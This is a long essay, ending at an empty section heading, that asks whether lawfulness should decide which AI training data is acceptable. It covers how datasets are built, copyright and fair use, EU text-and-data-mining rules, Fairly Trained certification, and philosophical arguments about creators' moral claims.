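# Is Legal Status the Right Test for AI Training Data? Copyright, Closed Datasets and Open Data

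## What training data is and what legal status it can have

Training data is the text, images, code or other material from which an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from an enormous amount of writing. People produced most of it for other purposes, as news reports, novels, encyclopedia entries, software or forum arguments, and developers asked few of the writers before using it. Developers measure text datasets in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word.

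Lee (2025), in *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, traces the practice of training AI on large datasets to academic researchers, who found after decades of work that larger and more varied datasets made better models. Companies then adopted the method on a commercial scale. By mid-September 2025, Lee writes, owners of the material had filed fifty copyright suits against AI companies in the United States. Judges have to decide whether the copying was lawful. People outside the courts are also debating whether lawfulness is the right standard for judging the practice.

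### How developers build a dataset

Developers usually combine training data from several sources. *What Carries Forward* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about their data, lists the main ones: existing public datasets, web crawls, data from the developer's own products, material licensed from outside parties, new material that people write or annotate for the developer, and text generated by other models.

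Much training data comes from crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and save what they find. Instead of running their own, many developers download the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that has saved more than 250 billion web pages over 17 years. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025), a study of how training works and how copyright law applies to it, scraped collections made up 82 percent of the training mix for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

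Books are harder to get, but developers value them because they are edited and cover many subjects. A developer can license the files or buy printed copies and scan them. Some have used shadow libraries, which are pirate sites that hold large numbers of complete books. User logs are another source. OpenAI, for example, trains on people's conversations with ChatGPT unless they opt out. Besides its quality, licensed material is commercially attractive because competitors may not be able to get it.

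Most of what a crawler saves never reaches a model. *CuraWeb* (2026) began with twelve years of Common Crawl, kept the English pages and removed exact duplicates, which reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Removing spam and adult sites left 39.1 billion. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, started from 252.6 billion documents and removed repetition aggressively, but planned to restore some so that the model would see the best documents more than once. Image datasets go through similar cuts. LAION-5B, a large public collection of captioned pictures, excludes 90 percent of the 50 billion image-and-caption pairs its makers found, for faults such as tiny pictures or captions that did not match.

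Removing duplicates, spam and bad captions improves a dataset but doesn't show who owns the items in it. Cleaning can even make ownership harder to trace, because programs that strip menus, "next" buttons and like-counters from web pages sometimes also remove the author's name and the copyright notice. Meta told a court that it had removed such notices along with other repetitive text, and that this was standard industry practice. Removing them erases part of an item's provenance, the record of where it came from and on what terms.

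During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares that prediction with the actual next token, then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right token a little more likely. In the U.S. Copyright Office's example, a line from *Pride and Prejudice*, the adjustment raises the probability of "people" after "There are few". Repeating this process over a vast dataset is called pre-training, and it produces most of what a model can do. Post-training then uses much less data, selected more carefully, to teach the model to follow instructions or handle particular tasks.

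### Where the copying happens

A developer copies a work several times before training begins: when downloading it, moving it between disks or converting the file, saving a filtered version, and loading the finished dataset onto the fast storage that training needs. During training, the machines also hold short-lived copies of each batch of text. The U.S. Copyright Office concludes that the steps needed to produce a dataset clearly involve the owner's exclusive right of reproduction. Most of the companies, scholars and trade groups that sent it comments either agreed or did not dispute the point. The copying is therefore lawful only if the developer has permission or a defence.

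Copying requires a legal basis even for pages that are filtered out before training, since a page must be downloaded before a filter can discard it. Deleting the dataset afterwards does not undo the copying.

It is much harder to say whether the trained model is itself a further copy. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (2026) argues that training is not reproduction as such, because it encodes statistical patterns and does not fix anyone's protected expression, though the article grants that more evidence on the technical steps would help. Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who serves as an independent adviser to the European Union's highest court, disagrees about training. His *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) finds that using works for training does involve reproducing them, and treats the finished model as a separate issue. Even if the article is right about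 the training step, its argument does not cover the files that a developer has to download first.

A model cannot store all of its training data because its weights are too small. The advocacy group Public Knowledge told the U.S. Copyright Office that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, take up 4 gigabytes, while its training images take up about 80,000. But Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that one language model had memorized at least one percent of its training data. Meta cited this finding to suggest that memorization is rare, but the dataset holds more than 200 million documents, so one percent is a lot of text. In another test, an image model given only the name "Ann Graham Lotz" produced a near-identical version of a portrait from its training data. The prompt contained no picture, so the portrait came from the weights. Duplicates in the data make memorization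 more likely, which is another reason for developers to remove them.

The Office therefore concludes that copying a model's weights can infringe a work only if the model has retained a substantial part of that work's protected expression. On this view, a model may be a copy of only a few of the works in its dataset.

A trained model can also outlast the stored copy of its training data. *Legal Implications in AI Development and Deployment*, by the law firm Sidley, compares training data to a textbook that students no longer carry once they have read it. If a licence expires, the contract may require the developer to delete the files, but the model will generally keep working without them. An owner therefore has the most bargaining power before training.

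### The classes of legal status

The legal status of an item of data consists of who owns it, what permission exists, and how the developer obtained the copy. Ownership and permission depend on the work, but how the developer obtained the copy depends on the particular file, so two identical files of the same novel can differ in status.

Bersh explains in *An Exceptional Formality Under Berne* that the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, has for more than a century required its members to protect a work automatically from the moment of its creation, without any formality such as registration or a © notice. An ordinary web page, a restaurant review or a long forum reply therefore belongs to somebody, usually the person who wrote it, if it has some originality. Developers often describe their data as "publicly available", but this does not establish who owns it. The U.S.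 Copyright Office notes that the phrase may mean only that the material is on the internet.

Copyright covers only expression. It protects the wording of a report on an earthquake, but anyone may repeat the magnitude. Press publishers in the EU have an additional right, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026) reports Szpunar's advice that this right also protects the form of an article and not the bare facts in it. This is of limited help to developers, because a crawler has to save the article to save the facts in it.

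An item of training data can fall into any of these classes:

| Legal status | Example | What constrains the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Uncopyrightable (outside copyright by its nature) | A US federal court opinion | Nothing in copyright law |
| Public domain (free of copyright; here, because it has expired) | *Pride and Prejudice*, from 1813 | Nothing in copyright law |
| Openly licensed (the owner gives everyone standing permission) | A Wikipedia article | The licence's conditions, such as crediting the writers and sharing adaptations on the same terms |
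| Licensed by contract | A photograph in a dataset that Getty Images licenses for an image generator | The price and the terms, which may limit the uses or the model versions |
| Copyrighted, used under an exception | A blog post that a developer copies in the EU, where the blogger has not objected | The conditions of the exception |
| Copied from a pirate source | A recent novel in Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from an unauthorized file-sharing site | The owner gave no permission, and the source had no right to supply the copy |
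| Restricted only by contract or secrecy | A factory's unpublished temperature readings | The holder can refuse access, or grant it on conditions, although copyright does not protect the facts |

Actual datasets mix these classes. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a language model whose training data includes court opinions, patents, Wikipedia, forum posts and old chat logs. It also includes about 950 billion words of questions and answers that the developers generated by running another model over existing documents. The legal status of the source documents may carry over to such generated text. The U.S. Copyright Office observes that rewriting or abridging works for a dataset can involve the owner's right to control adaptations.

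"Unlicensed" describes any copyrighted work that a developer uses without the owner's permission. The term covers both a blog post copied under a valid copyright exception and a pirated novel, so unlicensed use may or may not be lawful.

In the United States the exception that matters most is fair use, a doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying after a court has weighed four factors:

1. The purpose of the use, including whether it differs from the purpose of the original and whether it is commercial.
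2. The nature of the work. Courts tend to protect imaginative writing more strongly than factual writing.
3. How much of the work the copier took, and how important that part was.
4. The effect on the market for the original, or on its value.

Judges balance these factors case by case. The developer must prove that its use is fair, and the same act of copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. A company that relies on fair use therefore cannot be certain it was right until after it has built the product. US courts have so far reached different conclusions about AI training.

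The EU set its rule in advance, in Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining, which means automated analysis that looks for patterns and similar information. Owners can opt out of this exception by expressly reserving their works, for instance with a machine-readable notice. *The New Copyright Directive*, on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog, points out that the exception also covers mining for commercial purposes.

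Lawyers have disputed whether this exception covers generative AI. Verfassungsblog (2025) described the debate as still open and the fate of advanced AI training in the EU as dependent on it. In November 2026 Szpunar advised that the exception generally permits training. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule, and he considers the training questions in this case hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained on the articles at issue. Bersh has a more basic objection. If protection must come without formalities, requiring authors to post a notice to keep control of their work looks very much like a formality. Under ordinary copyright, copying normally requires the author's permission, whereas Article 4 allows it unless the author objects.

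### Open weights, open data and lawful data

The word "open" causes much confusion because it can refer to the model or to the data. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that others can download and run it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) gives Meta's Llama as a well-known example and notes that it can run on a laptop. The paper's list of model families with open weights also includes ones from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, but not Anthropic's Claude. Open-weight models can still come with restrictions. The licence for Llama 4, for example, does not automatically give permission to companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

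Published weights reveal little about the data used to produce them. Someone who downloads Llama gets a very large file of numbers but no list of the books used to train the model. To show what a model was trained on, its developer has to publish the training data too. Stoltz and colleagues mention the Allen Institute and EleutherAI, a research collective, as groups that share training materials along with their models.

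An open dataset is one that anyone can download, inspect and reuse. A closed dataset is proprietary, and only its holder, or those the holder chooses, can use or inspect it. Whether a dataset is open or closed does not determine whether its contents are lawful. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents an open dataset built from public domain and openly licensed text, so its contents are free to reuse as long as its makers judged the licences correctly. An older dataset, the Pile, was also open, and outsiders who inspected it could see that Books3, one of its 22 parts, contained pirated books.

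Legal status does not determine whether a dataset is open. An open dataset may infringe copyright, and a company may buy a licence for every photograph in its collection but let no outsider see them. Nor does an owner's permission always mean that the creator consents, since a publisher that holds the rights to a novel can license it for training while the novelist objects. Szpunar, introducing the first generative AI case to reach his court, cautioned that intellectual property law can deal with only a small fraction of what AI will bring about. The question is whether legal status should nevertheless decide which training data is acceptable, or whether the moral claims of creators, fair access to data and openness to outside inspection should also count, even against a dataset that breaks no law.

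## The view that legal status is the right test

The people who disagree most sharply about AI training often appeal to the same standard, copyright law. In January 2026 the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of artists and media organizations, launched an advertising campaign called "Stealing Isn't Innovation". Complete Music Update's *Hundreds of US creators tell big tech* (2026) reports that the signatories want AI companies to obtain licences before they train. The launch text, published in the musicians' union magazine Allegro as *"Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign launches* (2026), described the developers' practice as "illegal mass harvesting" and called licensing "consistent with established law". In October the Copyright Alliance (2026), a rights-holders' group, announced that it had asked a federal court to stop generative AI's "Stealing of Creative Works". Copying is stealing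 in this sense only if the copier needed permission and didn't have it, so the accusation depends on a reading of copyright law.

Developers argue that the same law permits training. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, which OpenAI was still updating in October 2026, the company describes its models as "grounded in fair use" and accuses the newspaper of asking the court "to ignore existing law". When a court ruled for Meta in 2025, a spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Meta Wins Pivotal AI Copyright Case, Despite Judge Calling Its Claims 'Nonsense'* called fair use "a vital legal framework" for the technology. On this view, a company that copies lawfully has taken nothing that belonged to anyone else and has nothing further to defend.

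Both sides also use moral language. The Authors Guild calls training without permission "exploitation", and the British Copyright Council has joined more than 31,000 signatories of a statement calling it an "unjust threat" to creators' livelihoods. OpenAI (2024) wrote that "legal right is less important to us than being good citizens". Each side's moral and legal claims support the same conclusion, so neither has had to choose between them. Someone who treated legal status as the test would have to accept even an unwelcome ruling as an answer to the ethical question, and none of these groups offers to do that.

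### The argument from disagreement

There is a serious case for accepting such a ruling. It runs in four steps:

1. People disagree about what is fair to creators, and more discussion is unlikely to end the disagreement.
2. The law can settle the matter in public, after hearing the people affected, in a way that binds the losers as well as the winners.
3. A company that sets its own standard is less accountable than one that follows a common rule.
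4. Legal status should therefore guide developers who choose data, buyers who choose models, and critics who judge them.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng illustrates the first step in The Batch's *Training Generative AI*. Nobody objects when programming students read open source code or art students copy paintings in a museum, so he asks why anyone should object when a computer learns in the same way. But he grants that a model can study far more pictures than any student, and can produce new ones so cheaply that human work loses value. He lists four remedies: a consistent way to opt out, compulsory payment, public funding for artists, and a time limit after which anyone may train on a work. A reasonable person could favour any of them. Even people who agree that developers need consent disagree about whose consent counts and whether a chance to opt out is enough.

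The second step is easiest to see in the lawsuits against OpenAI that a federal court in New York is hearing together. The parties there have to answer challenges that a company can avoid by deciding privately what is fair to authors. On September 1, 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice took OpenAI's side in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026). Four weeks later, the New York Times and other publishers filed a 21-page response asking the judge to give the statement no weight. They argued that it ignored the case record and the Copyright Office, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026). In *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026), the group Authors Alliance counts 55 outsiders besides itself that have filed briefs. The parties also test each other's evidence.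 OpenAI says the plaintiffs withdrew a key study after OpenAI showed that their lawyers had funded it without disclosing this.

OpenAI's record supports the third step. In May 2024 it promised Media Manager, a tool that would let creators keep their work out of future training, and Fortune (2024) reported that it would arrive by 2025. By January 2025, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025), the deadline had passed and the company had stopped mentioning the tool. Photographers who had been waiting for it had no tribunal to hear their complaints. In the New York litigation, by contrast, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details. The company called the demand an invasion of its users' privacy and appealed. When the appeal failed, it complied, "as we are obligated to do".

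If the argument works, a developer should make sure it has permission or a valid exception before it copies anything. A buyer can ask the developer to show its legal basis for copying, and a critic can name the rule that a developer broke. Companies can be more generous than the law requires, but nobody can fairly blame them if they aren't. Critics of the law can still campaign to improve it.

### Predictability and equal rules

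Clear rules also let people plan. Developers commit large sums to a model before they can sell it, and authors want to know what they can charge for. *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, argues that unclear copyright rules raise the cost of compliance and push companies toward more permissive countries. CCIA wants governments to treat learning from data as "a lawful and socially valuable activity".

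CCIA also wants the United States to keep fair use flexible, which is hard to reconcile with its wish for certainty. Fair use can adapt to new technology because it doesn't settle in advance what developers may copy. Predictability is therefore a better argument for a rule that does settle this than for fair use. This argument doesn't establish how much certainty any existing law provides.

The case for equal rules starts with competition. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and former AI executive, has said that developers skipped licences partly because they were racing to build the best models, and partly because "people feel they can get away with it". A company that paid for its data while its rivals copied theirs for free would be at a disadvantage. A common rule removes that disadvantage, whether it requires every company to buy licences or none.

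A rule that applies equally to everyone can still burden some more than others. The U.S. Department of Justice argues that a duty to license would leave training to the largest technology companies, since only they might be able to afford the fees, and that the money would go disproportionately to old media companies with large archives. *A Response to Opposition of the 'Stealing Isn't Innovation' Campaign* (IPWatchdog, 2026), which defends the creators' campaign, answers a similar worry. It argues that independent artists have "nothing to offer in a negotiation" without a duty to license, and that workable ways of licensing many small works at once already exist. Someone who accepts legal status as the test can take either side, because these arguments are about what the rule should be.

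A harder problem is that copyright law is national, while AI companies compete internationally. The Department of Justice warns that compulsory licences would handicap American developers against rivals in countries that "do not consistently respect" US intellectual property law. Rules also differ among countries that do respect copyright. CCIA contrasts Japan, Singapore, Israel and the EU, which have exceptions or similar rules that it reads as allowing AI training, with Britain, Australia and India, which are considering more restrictive or uncertain approaches. A company can therefore follow its own country's law and still compete with one that works under a looser rule.

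### Certification of models trained with permission

A buyer who wants to apply a legal test usually can't see the training data. Certification offers a partial way around this. Newton-Rex left Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion, in November 2023 because it trained on copyrighted work without asking. Two months later he launched Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies generative models. The rules in Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* admit only four kinds of training data:

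- data supplied for training under a contract with someone who has the right to grant it
- data under an open licence that suits the use
- data in the public domain everywhere in the world
- data that the developer fully owns

The same conditions apply to any outside model the developer builds on or uses to generate synthetic data. Otherwise a company could train one model on unlicensed novels, have it write a million stories, and present the stories as clean training data. Applicants must also investigate their suppliers' rights and record which data went into each training run. Fairly Trained re-evaluates every certificate annually, for a fee ranging from $500 for the smallest companies to $6,000 for the largest. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* explains that companies can also have individual models certified, because one product may contain several models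 with different training data.

This standard is stricter than the law. At its launch, Fairly Trained ruled out models that rely on fair use or a similar exception, since a developer that needs the exception presumably didn't get consent. A company could therefore win its fair use case in the highest court and still not qualify. Although the certificate uses legal categories, it tests for permission rather than lawfulness, so it fits the rights-holders' version of the legal test much better than the developers'.

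Fairly Trained's certificate requires rights-holders' consent, but not any particular payment or credit. The organization argues in *Why focus only on consent, rather than compensation and credit?* that rights-holders who can refuse can demand both. But a licence from a record label or a stock photo library counts as consent, even if the musician or photographer would have said no. Fairly Trained acknowledges that creators disagree about this.

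Fairly Trained also does not inspect the data. Applicants answer written questions about their data and internal procedures. "A lot of this is trust-based right now," Newton-Rex said in early 2024 in Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*. He thought this was adequate for the time being because companies that trained without licences were fairly open about it. That was reasonable while a certificate was worth little, but companies would have more reason to distort their answers if large customers began to insist on one.

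The scheme does not cover working conditions, so a dataset could have a valid licence for every photograph even if the people who labelled the photographs earned less than a living wage. Fairwork, which began at Oxford, audits labour standards in AI supply chains, including pay, safety, contracts and workers' right to organize, using testimony from workers and evidence from suppliers.

Fairly Trained started with nine certified companies, which worked on images, music and singing voices. When Newton-Rex spoke to Scientific American, he knew of no large language model that could qualify. Law360's *Accrediting Group Certifies 1st Large Language Model Trained On 'Clean' Data* (2024) reported that one qualified within months. A developer can therefore build a language model entirely on permitted text, though certification doesn't measure how capable the model is.

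### Unjust laws and old laws

An act can be legal and still be wrong. Hugh Stephens, in *Is it Ethical to Use Pirated Content for Commercial Purposes?*, says that what is ethical and what is legal are sometimes the same but "often not". His main example is Meta, which trained on books from LibGen, a large pirate library. Stephens considers this unethical for a company worth about $2 trillion, whatever the courts decide. He also thinks little of Singapore's rule that developers must have lawful access to the works they mine, because a company can satisfy it by buying a single copy.

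Laws can also forbid harmless acts. Stephens notes that Canadian law forbids breaking a digital lock to make a use that would otherwise be fair. A researcher who buys an e-book and unlocks it to study its vocabulary therefore breaks the law, although it is hard to see whom this hurts.

A supporter of the legal test can concede both examples. The claim was that people who disagree need a common standard, and such a standard can be useful without being just in every case. The alternative is to let each company depart from the law when its own ethics recommend it, and the Meta case counts against that. Some employees rightly raised ethical concerns about the pirated books, but the question went to "MZ", evidently Mark Zuckerberg, who approved the plan. The employees' concerns became public only when emails came out in the lawsuit.

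This reply works against a company that wants to do less than the law requires, but not against a critic who asks for more, because a company that pays authors when it doesn't have to is not abusing its discretion. So the argument from disagreement is a good reason to treat the law as a minimum, but a much weaker reason to treat it as all that developers owe.

A different objection is that Congress wrote fair use into the Copyright Act in 1976, before anyone was arguing about language models, and so cannot have settled that dispute as the second step of the argument requires. The U.S. Department of Justice answers by pointing to the House committee's 1976 report, in which the committee said it had "no disposition to freeze the doctrine", especially while technology was changing quickly, and that courts must be free to adapt it. Congress therefore left the courts to decide whether AI training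 is fair use.

That seems right, and it gives a final court ruling real authority. A developer's opinion before that ruling has much less, because it is only a prediction of what the courts will say. New legislation may not settle the question either. In its March 2026 recommendations, the White House encourages Congress to consider licensing frameworks or collective rights systems, but suggests that such a law should leave open when a licence is required.

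One reason not to rush is that a rule devised to restrain AI companies could later restrain authors, who also build on earlier books. Authors Alliance opposes a new theory of copyright harm that the plaintiffs have proposed in the OpenAI case. Kang reports that the group told the court that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it".

### The circle in "fair use"

Suppose a novelist asks whether it was fair to train on her books without her permission. The developer says yes, because it was fair use. She asks what made it fair use, and the developer replies that the purpose was new, the public benefits were large and her sales didn't suffer. Those are the points she wanted to argue about, so the legal term only makes the developer's case sound settled without adding to it.

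This circle exists because fair use is itself partly a judgement of fairness. The Supreme Court calls it an "equitable rule of reason", and judges may count the public benefits of the copying in its favour. OpenAI also links the two, insisting that fair use isn't "some technical legal term" and is fundamentally about knowledge belonging to everyone. That may be a good moral argument, but it then has to be defended on moral grounds.

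In *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI*, the law professor Matthew Sag argues that courts should decide fair use cases about generative AI on principles internal to copyright. If judges weighed every social effect instead, he argues, they would have to set misinformation, bias, lost jobs and perhaps human extinction against gains in productivity, education and science. A judge might have to let a developer scrape wildlife photographs to teach a program to recognize zebras, yet forbid the same process for human faces. Sag prefers narrower questions, such as whether the copying substitutes for the author's original expression. He admits that the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Google v. Oracle*, which counted public benefits, points toward a broader approach.

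Sag's version avoids the circularity, but a ruling that leaves out lost jobs can't settle whether the novelist's loss of her job was fair. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), Sag tells the New York court that individual rights are "a poor fit" for the harm that plaintiffs call market dilution, in which a flood of AI-made works drives down demand for human ones. He may be right about copyright law, but many authors would still say that this is the harm they fear most. Sag himself writes that keeping such issues out of copyright doesn't mean they don't matter. Fair use therefore can't answer the moral question independently, because a broad reading already includes that question and a narrow reading answers a different one.

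The best remaining defence is that a judge's verdict deserves more deference than the same opinion from a company's lawyers. Even a judge who relies on a sense of fairness has no stake in the outcome, has heard both sides and must give reasons that a higher court can reject. This is a reason to defer to courts once they have ruled, but it doesn't support a developer who declares its own conduct fair use beforehand.

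### Lawful as a minimum

These objections are compatible with a weaker view, that training data must be lawful to be acceptable but that lawfulness is not enough. Desai and Riedl (2024) take a similar position in *Between Copyright and Computer Science*. They defend broad access to data for research, but deny that a fair purpose excuses every way of obtaining a book, and they tell AI researchers that "just because they can do something, does not mean they should".

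When they aren't defending a lawsuit, some large developers also suggest that legality isn't the only test. Google's 2026 white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* calls training on public web pages "legally protected" and then says that "responsible" developers should let website owners refuse. Google had already written in *A practical approach to creative content and AI training* that the matter "goes beyond legal technicalities". When OpenAI gave publishers a way to block its crawler, it called the opt-out "the right thing to do".

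The case of the Canadian researcher with the unlocked e-book is a problem for the weaker thesis, because it suggests that legality isn't always necessary. A supporter can treat lawbreaking as a strong presumption against a developer. A harmless, non-commercial act might overcome that presumption, but a rich company with a pirated library could not. It would be better still to fix the law itself. Desai and Riedl propose that if courts require a legitimate copy of each book, they should also let people break digital locks for fair purposes. They also suggest a secure repository where researchers could train on books without receiving the files, at prices that give authors a share.

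A company also sets its own standard for anything it does beyond what the law requires. It can withdraw an opt-out or never deliver it, as happened with Media Manager. Newton-Rex predicted in PetaPixel that most creators would "never even hear about" that tool, but that it would still serve as a defence for using their work. Lawmakers can make a voluntary practice binding, as the EU did when it wrote an opt-out into its copyright directive. Until they do, the accountability that made legal status attractive as a test covers only what the law already requires.

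Desai and Riedl argue that training on a web page outside a paywall should count as fair use even if the page carries a "do not train" signal. Google thinks a responsible developer should offer and respect such controls. Both could be right. A developer that ignored the signal would then have broken no law, and anyone who objected would need other grounds.

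## The view that creators have moral claims whatever the law says

Some novels now carry a sentence on the copyright page forbidding anyone to train AI on the book. *Don't train your model on my novel* finds these notices in a sizeable minority of recent books, across many genres and from both self-published authors and traditional publishers. The notices probably have no legal force, but many people think a developer who reads one and trains on the book anyway wrongs the author, even if a court would allow it. On their view, creators have claims that don't come from copyright law, and the law can be judged by how well it respects those claims.

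Anyone who defends this view has to answer Andrew Ng's question of why a computer should need permission to learn when a student doesn't. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, says the central challenge is to find a right that lets creators restrict AI training without also restricting human learning and creativity. Philosophers have debated this since 2024, mostly using pictures as their example.

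### Theft of labour

In August 2022, a picture Jason Allen made mostly with the image generator Midjourney won first place in a fine arts competition at the Colorado State Fair. Artists organized against image generators and called them theft. Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, takes the protesters seriously and asks what kind of theft they could mean.

The phrase "the greatest art heist in history", used in an open letter, can't be meant literally, because an artist whose picture a crawler copies still has the picture. Plagiarism, which means taking credit for someone else's work, fits some cases, because image generators occasionally reproduce a picture from their training data. Goetze thinks this happens too rarely to be the main charge.

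Image models imitate styles far more often than they copy individual works. Soon after Stable Diffusion came out, users found they could get better fantasy scenes by adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish artist, to their prompts. Rutkowski objected publicly, and the developer disabled the feature for his work. He and other artists say demand for their commissions has fallen. But beginners have always imitated artists they admire, so imitation alone doesn't explain what is wrong with a model doing it.

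Goetze settles on theft of labour, and borrows an analogy from one of the protesters. A baker has to buy wheat from a farmer. AI companies, the protester wrote, have in effect built robots that harvest the farmer's field without asking and deliver the wheat to bakers. To explain why this is theft, Goetze turns to John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, who held that people come to own things by working on them. Applied to art, the argument runs:

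1. People own themselves, and therefore own their labour.
2. An artist works on materials that belong to nobody, such as language, ideas, techniques and old works in the public domain.
3. The artist's labour becomes part of the finished picture, so the artist owns it.
4. A developer who uses the picture without permission takes the product of that labour, like a baker who makes a cake from stolen grain.

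Goetze's argument is about ethics, not copyright law. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that hard work alone doesn't earn a copyright. So if Goetze is right, a developer could steal an artist's labour without infringing copyright.

The second step of the argument is weak because artists work not only with common materials but also with what they learn from pictures that other living artists own. If a developer steals by using those pictures, an illustrator who learns from them seems to steal as well. Goetze accepts that this leads to a dilemma in which either most art is theft or no art is, including art made with AI. Avoiding the dilemma requires a moral difference between the developer's borrowing and the illustrator's, and Goetze proposes several.

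### Custom and scale

Artists who post pictures online know that other artists may learn from them, and generally think this is good. Until recently, though, most did not know that anyone was collecting their pictures to train a model. Goetze compares them to people who share personal details on Facebook to keep in touch with friends, then discover that the company uses those details to target advertising. Custom lets one artist learn from another without asking, but no custom allows mass collection for AI, so a developer has to ask. A developer who doesn't ask treats the artist merely as a means.

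The appeal to custom is convincing for pictures that artists posted before 2022. It is less convincing for later ones, because an illustrator who uploads a picture today should expect that a crawler may copy it. Expecting this isn't the same as agreeing to it, just as people who know there are burglars in their street haven't consented to burglary. But a householder already has a right to keep burglars out, whereas the appeal to custom was supposed to show that artists have a comparable right. An author who prints a refusal notice is in a better position, since nobody can claim that custom implied her consent.

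Image generators also differ from illustrators in scale. An illustrator studies a limited number of pictures and works slowly, while a generator draws on as many as several billion and produces new ones very quickly. Locke allowed people to take things from the common stock only if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Looking at a picture doesn't use it up, so Goetze applies the condition to opportunities instead, drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that inequalities were just only if they benefited the worst off. Artists who already earn little lose work to image generators, while large technology companies gain.

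Goetze adds that ignoring artists' wishes on this scale damages their self-respect, and that doing so resembles the colonial seizure of land. Paying royalties would not repair the harm, because the artists would still lose their opportunities.

This complaint may be justified, but it isn't mainly about training data. Suppose a company trained an equally good generator on public domain paintings and licensed photographs. Illustrators would lose the same commissions to it, including those who had never put a picture online. In a footnote, Goetze says that a different kind of generator, trained on a smaller set of public domain or permitted images, would avoid the ethical faults of the popular ones. That is true if the fault is ignoring consent, but if the fault is destroying livelihoods, it is true only of a generator too weak to compete with illustrators.

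### Three complaints, two theories of copyright

Shoemaker's *Is AI Art Theft?*, also from 2024, keeps these complaints apart. It imagines an artist called David Davidson, who makes a modest living from commissions. His fans begin posting Midjourney pictures in his style, including one of Sherlock Holmes playing chess with Watson, a scene he has spent hours drawing for a customer. He could complain of three things:

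- **Displacement:** he loses commissions to a faster and much cheaper substitute.
- **Free-riding:** Midjourney profits from a style and an audience that he built, and pays nothing towards either.
- **Control of style:** strangers can now make pictures in his style for causes he detests.

Shoemaker asks whether any of these complaints is a good reason to change copyright law so that training counts as infringement. Displacement isn't one, because weavers had the same complaint about power looms, which copied nothing of theirs. Artists may deserve help when a machine displaces them, but Shoemaker sees no reason they should deserve more than weavers just because their work can be copyrighted.

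The free-riding complaint fits best with the dominant theory in Britain and the United States, that copyright exists to encourage people to produce useful works. If others can profit from Davidson's efforts without paying, he has less reason to make them. Shoemaker answers by comparing copyright with patents. A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention, but the inventor must first show that it is new, useful and not obvious. Of the US applications filed between 1996 and 2005, only 55.8 percent led to a patent. Copyright is automatic, and it forbids copying rather than every kind of use. If each drawing came with the powers of a patent, artists would need licences from everyone who had influenced them. Struggling artists would probably pay the big media companies far more than they received.

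To support artists' claim to control their style, Shoemaker draws on Immanuel Kant, who argued in 1785 that a book is its author's speech and that a publisher who prints it without permission makes the author speak unwillingly. But training a model on Davidson's pictures doesn't show them to an audience, so it doesn't make him say anything. A new picture in his style isn't his speech either, unless someone passes it off as his. If imitating his style were enough to wrong him, human imitators would wrong him too.

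Shoemaker also relies on the claim that generating an image involves no copying, and compares the process to a visitor to the Louvre filling a journal with the heights, materials and curves of the sculptures. A sculptor could learn from the journal, but it isn't a copy of any sculpture. The comparison fairly describes what a model retains from most of its training data, but it doesn't fit the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz that one model reproduced almost exactly. It also omits the files that a developer has to save before training.

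Shoemaker regards the picture files saved for training as harmless because no audience sees them. This is a good answer to Kant but a weaker one to the free-riding complaint, which is about who profits. Focusing on the saved files may also avoid the comparison with patents, because a rule against saving pictures for training would not stop anyone from looking at them.

Shoemaker argues that a legal right for artists against AI training alone would be ad hoc, since it would protect one profession from one technology without identifying anything the machine does to artists that other artists don't. People who want cheap pictures would also lose from it, probably more than artists would gain. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* nevertheless proposes such a right, and justifies it by the vast amounts of material that AI systems can process. The right isn't ad hoc if scale is a morally relevant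 difference.

In *why training ai cant be ip theft*, giovanh (2025) discusses a right that would let people view a work but not use it in a process that eventually creates something new. Read literally, such a right would forbid novelists to learn from the novels they read, so its wording would matter a great deal.

*The AI Copyright Trap* (2025) supports Shoemaker's position. It rejects the inference that if something has value, someone must have a property right in it. A favourable review can make a restaurant rich, but the critic has no claim on the profits. The critic's claim is easier to dismiss than Davidson's, since the restaurant doesn't put critics out of work. Shoemaker takes that threat seriously, comparing human artists to native plants, which grow in soil that earlier plants made and enrich it in turn, and AI images to an invasive species that may crowd them out. In response,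 Shoemaker proposes radically expanding public funding for the arts.

### Freedom of thought and the gallery's cameras

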